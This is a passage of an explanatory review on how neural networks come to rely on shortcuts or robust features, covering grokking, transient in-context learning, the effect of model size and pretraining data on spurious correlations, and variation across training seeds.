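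After enough training to learn XOR if the spurious feature were absent, the network's accuracy is close to 100% on ordinary examples and close to 0% on conflict examples. The proof covers a two-layer nonlinear network in which both layers learn by ordinary gradient descent, whereas earlier theoretical work often assumed that part of the network was fixed or used approximations such as the neural tangent kernel.

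The theorem's other assumptions are restrictive. The network must start with very small weights and train on large batches of new examples, and the share of conflict examples must shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. The theorem also describes the network at only one point in training, so it doesn't rule out a later switch to XOR.

LaBonte and Muthukumar found such a switch in simulations with a large enough share of conflict examples. The shortcut's weights grew and then shrank, and around step 500 several neurons began to learn XOR. The XOR and shortcut neurons were separate, and the network never fully lost the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues found the same pattern in their parity networks.

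For a single simplified neuron, the authors also calculated how long the switch takes. The shortcut first settles at a margin of log(λ/(1 − λ)), the same early value that Qiu and colleagues' loss gives. The core weight then grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) · log(λ/(1 − λ))

The table shows how many steps the core weight takes to overtake the shortcut, calculated from the paper's formula with a learning rate of 0.05 and a starting core weight of 0.01.

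| λ | Growth rate R | Steps until the core feature overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.40 | about 250 |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | about 1,200 |
| 0.999 | 0.014 | about 8,100 |

Training long enough would therefore favour the core feature at any of these values, even without weight decay. But the core feature takes more than 30 times as long to overtake at λ = 0.999 as at λ = 0.9, and it never overtakes at λ = 1.

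The formula is only a rough guide. It ignores interactions between neurons, and it is misleading for weak correlations. At λ = 0.5, there is no shortcut to overcome, yet the growth rate in the formula falls to zero because the simplified neuron gets its output strength from the shortcut.

### Does noise in training help?

Another theory links the outcome to the size of the *batch*, the set of examples used for each update. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, treat training as a game in which each example is a player. A player can strengthen either a core subnetwork or a shortcut subnetwork, and its payoff is the resulting fall in its own loss. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and a few players switch at random.

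After early training has strengthened the shortcut, the core strategy may work better if every player adopts it, but the shortcut is safer while the players are divided. Under the paper's assumptions, the players provably end up on the shortcut if each update uses the whole training set, and on the core strategy if each update uses a small random batch. This is because random batches sometimes bring together several players using the core strategy, and those players do better together.

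The theory assumes that both subnetworks already exist and share no neurons, so it doesn't explain why a network would learn both features. It also describes the outcome after unlimited training, and the authors acknowledge that their batches only approximate those in real training.

They tested the theory on Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two colours. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, with λ = 0.9 for colour. Networks learned colour first and the digits later. Smaller batches reduced reliance on colour, and random noise in the images increased it.

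These results support the direction of the predicted effect, but not its size. A network trained on the whole dataset at once got 97.1% of ordinary test images right, compared with 98.1% for one trained in batches of 128. A network that used only colour would score about 90%. Even if all of the full-batch network's errors were on conflict examples, it got about 71% of those right, so it was far from relying entirely on colour.

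The evidence for separate subnetworks is also weak. When Li and colleagues refitted the final layer to each feature, the digit version used three of its 32 neurons and the colour version used one other neuron. But random choices of three neurons and one neuron would have no overlap about 91% of the time.

In the XOR theorem, the network favours the shortcut even though it trains on random batches. This doesn't conflict with the previous result, because the theorem requires very large batches and covers a limited period of training. But together the two results show that random batches alone don't guarantee a switch to the core feature.

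### When the flexible strategy disappears

In the cases so far, a network either moves to the more general mechanism or gets stuck before it does. Training can also move a network away from the more general mechanism.

A language model can often pick up a task from examples in its input. Given a few made-up words and their meanings, for example, it can use those meanings in its answer. This is called *in-context learning*, and it doesn't change the model's weights. *In-weights learning* instead relies on associations that training has stored in the weights. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a task that a network can solve either way.

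Each training sequence contained eight pictures of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by one more picture for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the last picture, in different people's handwriting, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels instead. There were 1,600 characters, with 20 pictures of each.

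The test for in-context learning replaced the usual labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random in each sequence. Stored associations don't help on this test, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. A 12-layer transformer first did well on the test, then gradually got worse as its in-weights learning improved, while its training loss fell throughout. An earlier study with the same settings did not show the decline because it stopped training after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked.

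The researchers describe this as "in a sense" the opposite of grokking, because the network moves from a more general solution to a less general one. Making the network deeper didn't prevent the decline. Adding more characters slowed it, as did making some moderately more common than others. When the imbalance was extreme, in-context learning never appeared.

Weight decay had the strongest effect. At suitable strengths, in-context learning lasted until the end of training, but the network stored few or no associations. The researchers infer that the in-context circuit needs smaller weights. This agrees with the efficiency account, since storing labels takes extra weights for each new character, while matching and copying does not. Weight decay helped when applied to the layers that other research has linked to stored facts, but not when applied to the attention layers alone.

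### Two strategies with a shared layer

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the decline in a much smaller transformer to find out what was changing inside the network. It had two layers, each made up of eight *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the sequence. Each sequence contained only two labelled pictures before the final one, and the pictures came from a set of 12,800 characters.

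In the strategy that replaced in-context learning, the network recalled which label belonged to the final character, but gave the right answer reliably only if that label appeared somewhere in the sequence. The researchers call this *context-constrained in-weights learning*, referred to below as the "stored-label strategy".

They used one test to detect each strategy and another to see which one determined the answer. This last test swaps the two labels in the sequence. Suppose the network has learned that character X has label 24 and character Y has label 25. The test sequence shows X with label 25 and Y with label 24, then asks for the label of X. In-context learning gives 25, while the stored-label strategy gives 24.

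| Test | In-context learning | Stored-label strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar characters with new labels, 0 and 1 | Works | Fails |
| Right label present, but with a different character | Fails | Works |
| Labels swapped | Gives the label in the sequence | Gives the label from training |

The swapped sequences are conflict examples, so they measure reliance, while the other two tests measure presence. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, but over that period the network's answers to the swapped sequences moved from the labels in the sequence to the labels from training. Ordinary training sequences would not have revealed this change.

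The two strategies also share part of the network. In-context learning works in two steps:

1. First-layer heads add information about each character to the label that follows it.
2. Second-layer heads find the label whose character matches the final one, and copy that label to the output.

In the stored-label strategy, the second layer still finds a label and copies it. But the first-layer heads attend to each label itself instead of the character before it, so the second layer matches the final character to the label that character had in training.

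To confirm this, the researchers took saved copies of the network from different stages of training and replaced each copy's second layer with the one from the end of training. Except in copies from early in training, this made little difference to their behaviour, even when they still relied on in-context learning. When the researchers froze the first layer partway through training, the behaviour stopped changing. So the switch took place almost entirely in the first layer.

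This differs from the parity and XOR networks, where the two mechanisms used mostly separate neurons. Here, removing the second layer would disable both strategies, so the network's output isn't simply the sum of two independent circuits.

Sharing a layer also helped in-context learning to develop. A new network learned very slowly on data that required in-context learning, but it learned quickly when its second layer came from a network that had finished learning the stored-label strategy. The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition *coopetition*.

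### Why the faster strategy lost

Singh and colleagues built a simple model of the competition, with a loss of the form

L = (E₁ + μ) · E₂ + β · C

E₁ is the error of in-context learning, and E₂ is the error of the stored-label strategy. C is a penalty for having both strategies at once, and β sets its strength. The constant μ is a small disadvantage that in-context learning keeps even when fully learned. The first part of the loss falls to zero if E₂ does, but if only E₁ falls to zero, a loss of μ·E₂ remains, so training continues to improve the stored-label strategy.

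In the model, the stored-label strategy has more numbers to learn and develops more slowly, so in-context learning appears first and is later replaced. If μ is zero, in-context learning has no disadvantage and is not replaced.

In the original data, in-context learning usually had to match a picture to a different drawing of the same character in the sequence. The researchers made the two pictures identical, which should remove this disadvantage. In-context learning then persisted in the small network. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer network, although they had not trained that network on the original data long enough for in-context learning to disappear completely.

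Neither strategy is robust in every respect. In-context learning works with new labels but needs a matching character in the sequence, while the stored-label strategy works without a match but fails when labels change. The correct answer on a swapped sequence depends on what the labels mean. If they are fixed names, the sequence contains a mistake and the stored label is correct, but if labels can differ between sequences, the label in the sequence is correct. The training data fit both interpretations, so although the experiment shows a more rigid strategy replacing a flexible one, it doesn't show that the network switched from a core feature to a spurious one.

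### Can a network stop generalising after grokking?

Some networks reportedly grok and later lose the ability to generalise, even though their training data stay the same. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) calls this *anti-grokking* and reports it after about 10 million training steps without weight decay. It differs from ungrokking, which researchers cause by removing training data.

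Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, found that two networks lost their ability to generalise late in training. One was a three-layer network trained on a small set of handwritten digits. Its test accuracy began to rise after about 100,000 steps, peaked at around a million and had fallen sharply by 10 million, while its training accuracy remained perfect. The other was a transformer trained on modular addition.

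It is unclear how complete the loss was for the digits. According to the paper's abstract, both networks fell to chance level, but a figure shows accuracy on the digits falling only to about 50%, when guessing among ten digits would give 10%.

To find the cause, the researchers randomly rearranged each layer's weights, which destroys any learned pattern, and compared the result with what purely random weights would produce. Large deviations, which they call *correlation traps*, are a sign that some individual weights have unusual values. These traps became common as test accuracy fell. In the digit network, the researchers linked particular traps to the memorisation of individual training images. They argue that this state differs from the memorisation before grokking, so it isn't a return of the original memorising circuit.

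Weight decay reduced both the traps and the fall in accuracy in the digit network, but didn't eliminate them. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) reports the same difference, and finds almost no traps before accuracy starts to fall. This timing makes the traps a possible warning sign, but doesn't by itself show that they cause the fall in accuracy.

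These reports show that good test accuracy can be lost after grokking, but they cover only a few small networks, and the clearest collapse happened without weight decay. They don't contradict the efficiency account, which relies on weight decay to maintain the generalising circuit.

### What sets the direction

Training favours whichever mechanism gives the lowest sum of training loss and weight penalty, whether or not that mechanism is robust. The in-context experiments provide the clearest evidence, because researchers could preserve the same strategy either by penalising the weights or by changing the data so that the strategy worked better.

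When the alternative is memorisation, the total favours the robust mechanism if there is enough data and something restrains the weights. When the alternative is a shortcut, the total favours the robust mechanism if there are enough conflict examples for relying on the shortcut to raise the loss substantially. The share of conflict examples also determines how long the change takes, so training may end while the network still relies on a shortcut that it would have stopped using with more training.

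The order in which strategies develop can matter too. Singh and colleagues first trained networks on data that only the stored-label strategy could solve, then switched them to data that also allowed in-context learning. In-context learning appeared for a while if they switched early, but never appeared if they waited until the stored-label strategy was fully formed. A network's earlier training can therefore determine whether a second mechanism develops at all. The experiment doesn't show that an early start can permanently block a better strategy, because the stored-label strategy would have become dominant on these data anyway.

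## Do larger models and more pretraining data favour the robust mechanism?

"Scale" can mean the number of parameters in a network, the amount of pretraining data, or the amount of task data per parameter. Developers usually increase parameters and pretraining data together, so comparing a small language model with a large one doesn't separate their effects.

Model size, pretraining data and task data should affect reliance on the robust mechanism differently. Extra parameters make it easier for a network to store conflict examples as exceptions, so it can fit its training data and still keep a shortcut. Extra pretraining can teach the network the core feature before it sees the biased data. As the previous section explained, more task data helps only if it includes more conflict examples.

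### When larger networks do worse

The clearest evidence that size can hurt comes from image classifiers. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues varied the size of networks trained on CelebA and Waterbirds in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020). *Overparameterization* means making a network larger than necessary to fit every training example.

They trained with a *reweighted* loss, which gives every group of examples the same total influence:

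L = average of ℓ / p_g

Here ℓ is the loss on one example and p_g is its group's share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images, so each of those images has a weight of about 86, and misclassifying one adds a lot to the weighted loss.

For CelebA, they trained a ten-layer image network at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they froze a pretrained network and trained a simple classifier on up to 10,000 random combinations of its outputs.

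| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 87.6% | 74.4% |
| CelebA | Wide enough to fit every image | 100% | Fell below 40% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random combinations | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Waterbirds | Enough combinations to fit every image | 100% | 57.6% at best |

The problem did not show up in average test accuracy, which improved with size on both datasets. With the ordinary loss, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size. Reweighting raised worst-group accuracy only in the smaller models, so the harm from increasing size was the loss of that benefit.

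Every classifier in the Waterbirds experiment started from the same frozen image features. The large classifiers had at least as much information about the bird as the small ones, but they relied on it less.

### Storing as few examples as possible

Sagawa and colleagues explain the result in terms of memorisation. A small model can't memorise the conflict examples, and reweighting increases the loss from errors on them, so the model has to find a pattern that works for every group. A large model can memorise whatever examples its rule gets wrong, so training tends to favour the rule that leaves the fewest to memorise.

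That rule can be the shortcut, because a noisy core feature has exceptions too. The researchers showed this in a linear model whose input contains one number for the core feature, one for the spurious feature, and many that are pure noise. With enough noise inputs, each training example has a nearly unique pattern of noise. The model can then memorise an example by putting weight on its pattern, which barely changes its predictions on other examples.

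They then compared the squared size of the weights that each rule needs to fit all the training data:

- with the shortcut, at most a + b·n_conflict
- with the core feature, at least c·n

Here n is the number of training examples, n_conflict is the number of conflict examples, and a, b and c are constants.

Suppose the spurious feature has almost no noise, while the typical noise in the core feature is as large as its signal. The core feature then points to the wrong label on about 16% of examples. With 10,000 training examples and λ = 0.95, a model that relied on the core feature would have to store about 1,600 examples, compared with 500 for a model that relied on the spurious feature.

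The paper proves that a sufficiently large model gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong under certain assumptions, including that at most about 1 in 2,000 examples is a conflict example. A model without the noise inputs gets less than a quarter of its worst group wrong when trained with the reweighted loss under similar conditions. Reweighting doesn't help the large model because, without a lasting penalty on its weights, training leads to the same decision boundary however the groups are weighted.

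In the previous section, the core rule fitted every example, so a large enough dataset eventually favoured it. If the core feature is noisy, both rules have exceptions that the network must memorise, and their number grows in proportion to the dataset. More data from the same source then doesn't change which rule takes less capacity to learn, as long as the network can still memorise the exceptions.

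Simulations with 3,000 examples and λ = 0.9 support the explanation. Worst-group accuracy was 71.5% for the best small model and about 45% for very large ones. Larger models no longer did worse when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise, made it much less informative, or balanced the groups.

### Is the problem too many parameters for the data?

An experiment by Sagawa and colleagues contradicts one possible reading of these results, that a network relies on shortcuts when it has too many parameters for its training set. They randomly discarded examples until every group was as small as the smallest one. This left 3.4% of CelebA, or about 5,500 images, so a network of a given size had about 29 times as many parameters per image as before.

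Larger networks trained on these balanced data had better worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, a large network reached 84.9%, compared with 74.4% for the small network trained on all the images with reweighting. Their average accuracies were almost the same, at 88.9% and 88.7%.

The ratio of parameters to data therefore doesn't determine by itself which mechanism the model favours. Discarding images made memorisation easier, but it also removed most of the examples on which the shortcut worked. A model using the core rule then had fewer exceptions to memorise, and the shortcut lost its advantage.

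Ordinary test results can also fail to distinguish the two rules. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on the spurious correlation can reduce a regression model's loss on test data from the same source as the training data. A developer who picks the model size with the lowest ordinary test loss may therefore pick one that relies more on the shortcut.

### Pretrained networks

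Reweighting requires labelling the spurious feature in every training example, which is often impractical. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested the effect of model size under ordinary training, without those labels. They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT, and trained each model until it fitted all or nearly all of the training data.

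| Starting weights | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Larger models did better | Larger models did better | Little change |
| Random | Little change | Little change | Little change |

On Waterbirds, a pretrained 152-layer network had a worst-group error about 18% lower than an 18-layer one. Larger models did not do clearly worse in any of the comparisons.

This is compatible with the earlier result, because ordinary training also produced poor worst-group accuracy at every model size there, and a network that already relies on the shortcut has little robustness to lose.

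The improvement on Waterbirds may also be due to what larger networks learned in pretraining, rather than to having more parameters for the task. Izmailov and colleagues found that a large pretrained network can contain nearly all the bird information it needs before it trains on that dataset. On CelebA, networks could learn hair colour well starting from random weights, so better pretraining had less to add.

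Increasing model size also helped less than using the group labels. Pham and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 39.5% for ordinary training, against 84.6% reported in earlier work for Group DRO, which uses those labels.

### The effect of balancing the classes

In later experiments, the benefit of size depended on how the classes were balanced, which Pham and colleagues didn't vary. Waterbirds has about 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird, and CelebA has about 5.7 people without blond hair for every blond person. Researchers can balance these classes using only the ordinary class labels. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of doing so.

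Discarding examples from the larger class worked best on CelebA, because it kept all the blond men and increased their share of the data. On Waterbirds it hurt performance, because discarding landbirds removed many of the few pictured on water. Discarding only some of the larger class and then sampling the smaller one more often worked better there.

Sampling more often from the smaller class, without discarding any data, caused worst-group accuracy to collapse on CelebA and CivilComments as training continued. The researchers think the networks overfitted the rare group because they saw its few examples repeatedly.

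They then fine-tuned pretrained models with between 3.4 million and 101 million parameters. With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as model size increased, and it fell most on CivilComments.

LaBonte and colleagues also recorded the size at which each model could fit every training example. Beyond that size, worst-group accuracy fell slightly on CivilComments but kept rising on Waterbirds and CelebA. So a network that can store all the exceptions doesn't always rely more on the shortcut. The researchers don't know why the datasets differ.

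Gains were largest, up to 40 percentage points, among models that couldn't fit all their training data, compared with up to 12 points among those that could. This agrees with the memorisation account, since conflict examples continue to influence training when a network can't memorise them. But the smallest models may simply have been bad at the task, in which case extra size would have helped on every group.

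### More pretraining data

In language models, pretraining can change which of two features a model relies on long after it can detect both. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, studied this with RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. They pretrained three models on each of four amounts of text, from 1 million to 1 billion words. They also tested the public version of RoBERTa, which they estimated was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

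The researchers built 20 ambiguous tasks by pairing four linguistic features with five surface features. One linguistic feature was whether the main verb ends in "-ing". "Cats who eat mice are purring" has this feature, but "Cats who are eating mice purr" doesn't, so a model has to work out the sentence's structure. A surface feature might be whether the sentence contains "the" or is capitalised like a title.

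Each experiment had the same basic design:

1. As a control, fine-tune the model to classify sentences by one feature alone, then test it on sentences of a different form. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a specific task.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy on ambiguous sentences, in which the linguistic and surface features always agree (λ = 1).
3. Test that copy on conflict examples, again in a different form, and score its answers from −1 (always the surface rule) to +1 (always the linguistic rule).
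4. Repeat the second step with conflict examples making up 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training set, and labels that follow the linguistic rule.

Almost all the models passed most of the controls. The exceptions were two features that models pretrained on less than 100 million words handled badly: whether a sentence contains an adjective, and the grammatical difference between "Sue is eager to sleep" and "Sue is likely to sleep".

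Preferences took far more text to change.

| Pretraining text | Without conflict examples | Share of conflict examples at which the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | Surface rule | Never fully won, even at 1% |
| 10 million words | Surface rule | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million words | Surface rule | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Surface rule | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
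| About 30 billion words | Often the linguistic rule, but not reliably | Already mixed at 0% |

The training sets had 10,000 sentences, so 0.1% is ten conflict examples. On one task, the linguistic feature was an irregular past-tense verb and the surface feature was title-style capitals. Ten conflict examples were enough for the public model to adopt the linguistic rule, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed a hundred.

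The results also depended on the surface feature. Most models did not rely on sentence length, even without conflict examples, but they relied much more on capitalisation than on the linguistic features. Feature availability has a similar effect in image networks.

The controls are weaker evidence than last-layer retraining that a model already had the linguistic feature, because fine-tuning can change every layer. They show that the model could easily learn to use the feature, but fine-tuning may also have strengthened it. Still, if a model passed the control and then followed the surface rule, this was clearly not because it was unable to learn the linguistic rule.

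The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the amount of text. Warstadt and colleagues chose the model size separately for each amount, to avoid overfitting small datasets. The public model had also trained on news and web pages, while the others trained only on encyclopaedia articles and books. They tested no amounts between 1 and 30 billion words, so it is unclear how much text the change in preference requires.

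### Fine-tuning after trillions of tokens

Much more pretraining doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid surface patterns. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied OLMo-2, a family of language models pretrained on 3 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). That is tens of times as much text as the public RoBERTa was pretrained on.

They fine-tuned the models on pairs of related names, such as Paris and France, from four domains, including places and creative works. The type of relation determined the sentence pattern. For example, pairs linking a place to its country might appear as "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". The wording didn't reveal the domain, but the sequence of parts of speech did, because each sequence always occurred with the same kind of pair.

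The researchers then tested the models with the usual pattern and with a pattern from another domain. They also replaced important words with their opposites, or paraphrased the sentence. These are the results for the versions that developers had already trained to follow instructions:

| Test | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pattern | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Pattern from another domain | 42% | 51% | 40% |
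| Usual pattern, opposite meaning | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Paraphrase within the domain | 53% | 75% | 84% |

All three models lost 41 to 54 points when the pattern changed domain, and the largest model lost the most. They also gave the same answer on most sentences with the opposite meaning, so the sentence pattern often mattered more than what the words meant.

Larger models handled paraphrases within a domain better. But on paraphrases of patterns from another domain, accuracy rose from 44% to 63% and then fell to 50% as model size increased. A model that handles new wording may therefore still rely on the link between pattern and domain.

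This shortcut differs from those in Warstadt and colleagues' tasks because a sentence pattern can indicate what kind of answer to give but can't supply the fact that Paris is in France. The model must still retrieve that fact, and it seems to do so less reliably when the pattern points to another domain.

Shaib and colleagues conclude that neither size nor instruction training prevents the problem. Their experiment doesn't show whether more pretraining would reduce it, because they didn't compare versions of one model with different amounts of pretraining.

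### Shortcuts in the prompt

A language model can also pick up a shortcut from its prompt, through in-context learning. Suppose a prompt contains several film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", and every positive one includes the word "overall". The model might then label a new review by whether it contains that word.

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) put shortcuts in prompts for classifying text and extracting information from it, and found that larger models were more likely to use the shortcuts (*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*).

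Wei and colleagues (2023) studied prompts with flipped labels, where positive reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa. Larger models were more likely to follow the flipped labels, even though these contradicted what the words meant in pretraining.

Both results could arise because larger models are better at finding patterns in a prompt, whether the pattern is an unusual labelling rule or an accidental clue. Whether following flipped labels is the robust choice depends on what the labels are meant to do, as with the swapped labels in Singh and colleagues' experiments.

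### Quirks from post-training

*Post-training* turns a pretrained language model into an assistant, using examples from many sources, each of which may contain accidental patterns. In the data for Tülu 3, a family of models with openly released training data, 85% of the about 2,000 uses of "elucidate" are in a single coding dataset. The smallest Tülu 3 model sometimes answered formally worded requests with unrequested code.

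In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) used Tülu 3 to test whether increasing model size removes such quirks. The three Tülu 3 models have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and used the same data for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

The researchers added a suspected trigger to ordinary prompts and measured how much more often the quirk appeared. They compared three quirks across the sizes:

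- Questions in Malay or Indonesian got unusually short answers.
- The phrase "Write a Python function" led to code without the usual introductory sentence.
- A maths problem with a story about a character got a solution in a particular format.

All three models had clearly learned the quirks, and the researchers saw no obvious pattern by size. The 8-billion-parameter model was the most consistently affected, which may partly reflect how they chose the quirks, since it was their main testbed. Three quirks and three sizes are enough to rule out the idea that size reliably removes these correlations, but not to establish a small trend.

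Changing the data had a much clearer effect. Tülu 3 learned from about 250 examples to reject questions about false inventions, such as James Watt's aeroplane, but it also sometimes rejected the fact that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues trained models with fewer of these examples, or with added questions about real inventions, the models rejected fewer true facts. The added questions acted as conflict examples, because they had the same form as the questions about false inventions but needed the opposite response.

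### When larger models give worse answers

Larger models do worse on some tasks, a pattern called *inverse scaling*. This may sometimes be evidence that size increases reliance on shortcuts, but it can also have other causes. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reviews the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition that identified 11 such tasks, and lists spurious correlations among the causes, along with distracting information and memorised patterns.

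The decline also doesn't always continue. On some tasks, accuracy falls as models grow and then recovers in still larger ones, a pattern called *U-shaped scaling*. Comparing only two model sizes can't distinguish this from a steady fall.

Hakim's own experiments point to a cause unrelated to shortcuts. He tested 31 models, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from standard benchmarks. On 115 of the problems, small models (up to 10 billion parameters) outscored large ones (at least 70 billion) by an average of 28.4 points.

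Large models gave longer answers to these problems, so Hakim asked seven models to be brief, for example by answering maths problems in at most 50 words. The larger models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the smaller models' accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. The larger models overtook the smaller ones on the selected problems from two benchmarks, one of school maths and one of science and technical subjects, but didn't catch up on a reading benchmark.

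According to Hakim, the larger models often had the ability to solve the problem but made mistakes while elaborating. If so, their lower accuracy came from how they produced the answer, and an experimenter who saw only the scores could easily conclude, wrongly, that the models were relying on a shortcut.

Hakim's choice of problems weakens this explanation. Large models had tended to get these problems wrong with the original prompt, so almost any change to the prompt might have corrected some of their answers. Comparing the brief prompt with a reworded prompt that allowed long answers would show how much of the improvement came from brevity. The larger models also wrote slightly fewer explicit reasoning steps than the smaller ones, even though their answers were longer, so "too much reasoning" is only a rough description of what went wrong.

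### Why no single direction follows

The table lists the main results by the kind of scale that changed. Some of the reasons in the last column are inferences that have not been tested directly.

| Axis | Setting | Shift as scale increases | Proposed reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Image classifiers with reweighted groups | Towards the shortcut | Larger models can store the conflict examples |
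| Parameters | The same tasks with balanced groups | Towards the core feature | The shortcut no longer saves memorisation |
| Parameters | Pretrained models, ordinary training | Towards the core feature, or little change | Larger models start with better features |
| Parameters | Pretrained models, suitable class balancing | Mostly towards the core feature | Balancing limits overfitting to rare groups |
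| Parameters | Sentence patterns in OLMo-2 and quirks in Tülu 3 | No clear direction | Fine-tuning data contain too few conflict examples |
| Parameters, often with more pretraining | Shortcuts in prompts | Towards the shortcut | Larger models may find patterns in prompts more easily |
| Pretraining data | Ambiguous tasks with RoBERTa | Towards the linguistic feature | Pretraining teaches which features are useful |
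| Task data relative to parameters | Modular addition | Towards the rule, above a critical dataset size | Memorising takes more weight with each example |
| Task data relative to parameters | Shortcut tasks | Depends on the mix of examples | Both rules may leave exceptions to store |

A larger network is usually better at extracting the core feature, but it is also better at extracting the spurious feature and at memorizing the exceptions to either. Which effect matters most depends on the data and the training method. In CelebA, replacing reweighting with balanced groups reversed the effect of width.

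Pretraining can make a model more likely to prefer a linguistic feature, as it did for RoBERTa, but later training can still lead the model to rely on an accidental pattern when few training examples contradict that pattern.

Many of these studies also compare only a few models at each size. Networks of the same size can differ between training runs, so a small difference between two sizes may not be an effect of size.

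## Why do identical training runs end up with different mechanisms?

Training the same network twice, on the same data and with the same settings, can produce networks that rely on different mechanisms. Training involves random choices, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the examples. A number called the *seed* sets these choices, so changing the seed gives a new run that is otherwise identical.

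The seed matters most when two mechanisms fit the training data about equally well. The loss is then nearly the same for both, so small random differences can determine which one the network relies on.

### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, where the task is to classify how one sentence relates to another. Every copy started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the new final layer and the order of the training examples.

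On ordinary test pairs, the copies were almost indistinguishable. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

The researchers then used HANS, a test set that exposes shortcuts based on word overlap. One of its pairs is "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The second sentence contains exactly the same words as the first but doesn't follow from it. A model that relies on word overlap will predict that it does, so the pair is a conflict example.

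The table shows the accuracy of the 100 copies on five kinds of conflict examples. HANS has only two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
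| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Across all five kinds, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. When word overlap gave the right answer, every copy scored at least 93%. Even the best copies were therefore far from handling the grammar reliably, and the copies differed in how strongly their answers relied on overlap.

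The seed doesn't always matter. Every copy failed on passive sentences (last row), so the training data and the pretrained weights led to the same shortcut on these sentences each time.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many different solutions that fit the data equally well, so which one a run reaches is essentially arbitrary. They expect networks whose design favours one kind of rule to vary less. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* reports an example in a task that a network can solve either by counting or by tracking a nested structure. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, consistently learned the nested rule, whereas the rule transformers learned varied with the seed and the training settings.

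### How a small difference can grow

LaBonte and Muthukumar's formula for the XOR task, in which a network first learns a shortcut, suggests one way a small random difference could matter. In their simplified neuron, the core weight grows exponentially, so a neuron that starts with twice the core weight stays a fixed number of steps ahead. With their learning rate of 0.05, that lead is about 35 steps at λ = 0.9 and about 1,000 at λ = 0.999.

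If training stops during that interval, one network relies on the core feature and the other still relies on the shortcut. More training would remove this difference, because both neurons eventually switch. But some differences between seeds seem to last, and researchers have tried to explain them by the shape of the loss.

### Paths between solutions

Suppose two trained networks, A and B, have the same design. Researchers can mix their weights in any proportion:

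θ(t) = (1 − t)·θ_A + t·θ_B

The interpolated network is network A at t = 0 and network B at t = 1. At t = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two. If the loss stays low for every t between 0 and 1, the two networks lie in the same *basin*. If the loss rises in between, there is a *barrier*. For example, if both networks have a loss of 0.4 and the loss peaks at 0.9 at t = 0.5, the barrier has a height of 0.5.

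*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) used ordinary MultiNLI examples to measure the barriers between all of McCoy and colleagues' copies. The copies fell into two clusters, with low barriers within each cluster and higher barriers between the two.

| | Larger cluster (88 copies) | Smaller cluster (12 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Average MultiNLI accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
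| Average accuracy on word-overlap conflict examples | 30.1% | 9.6% |

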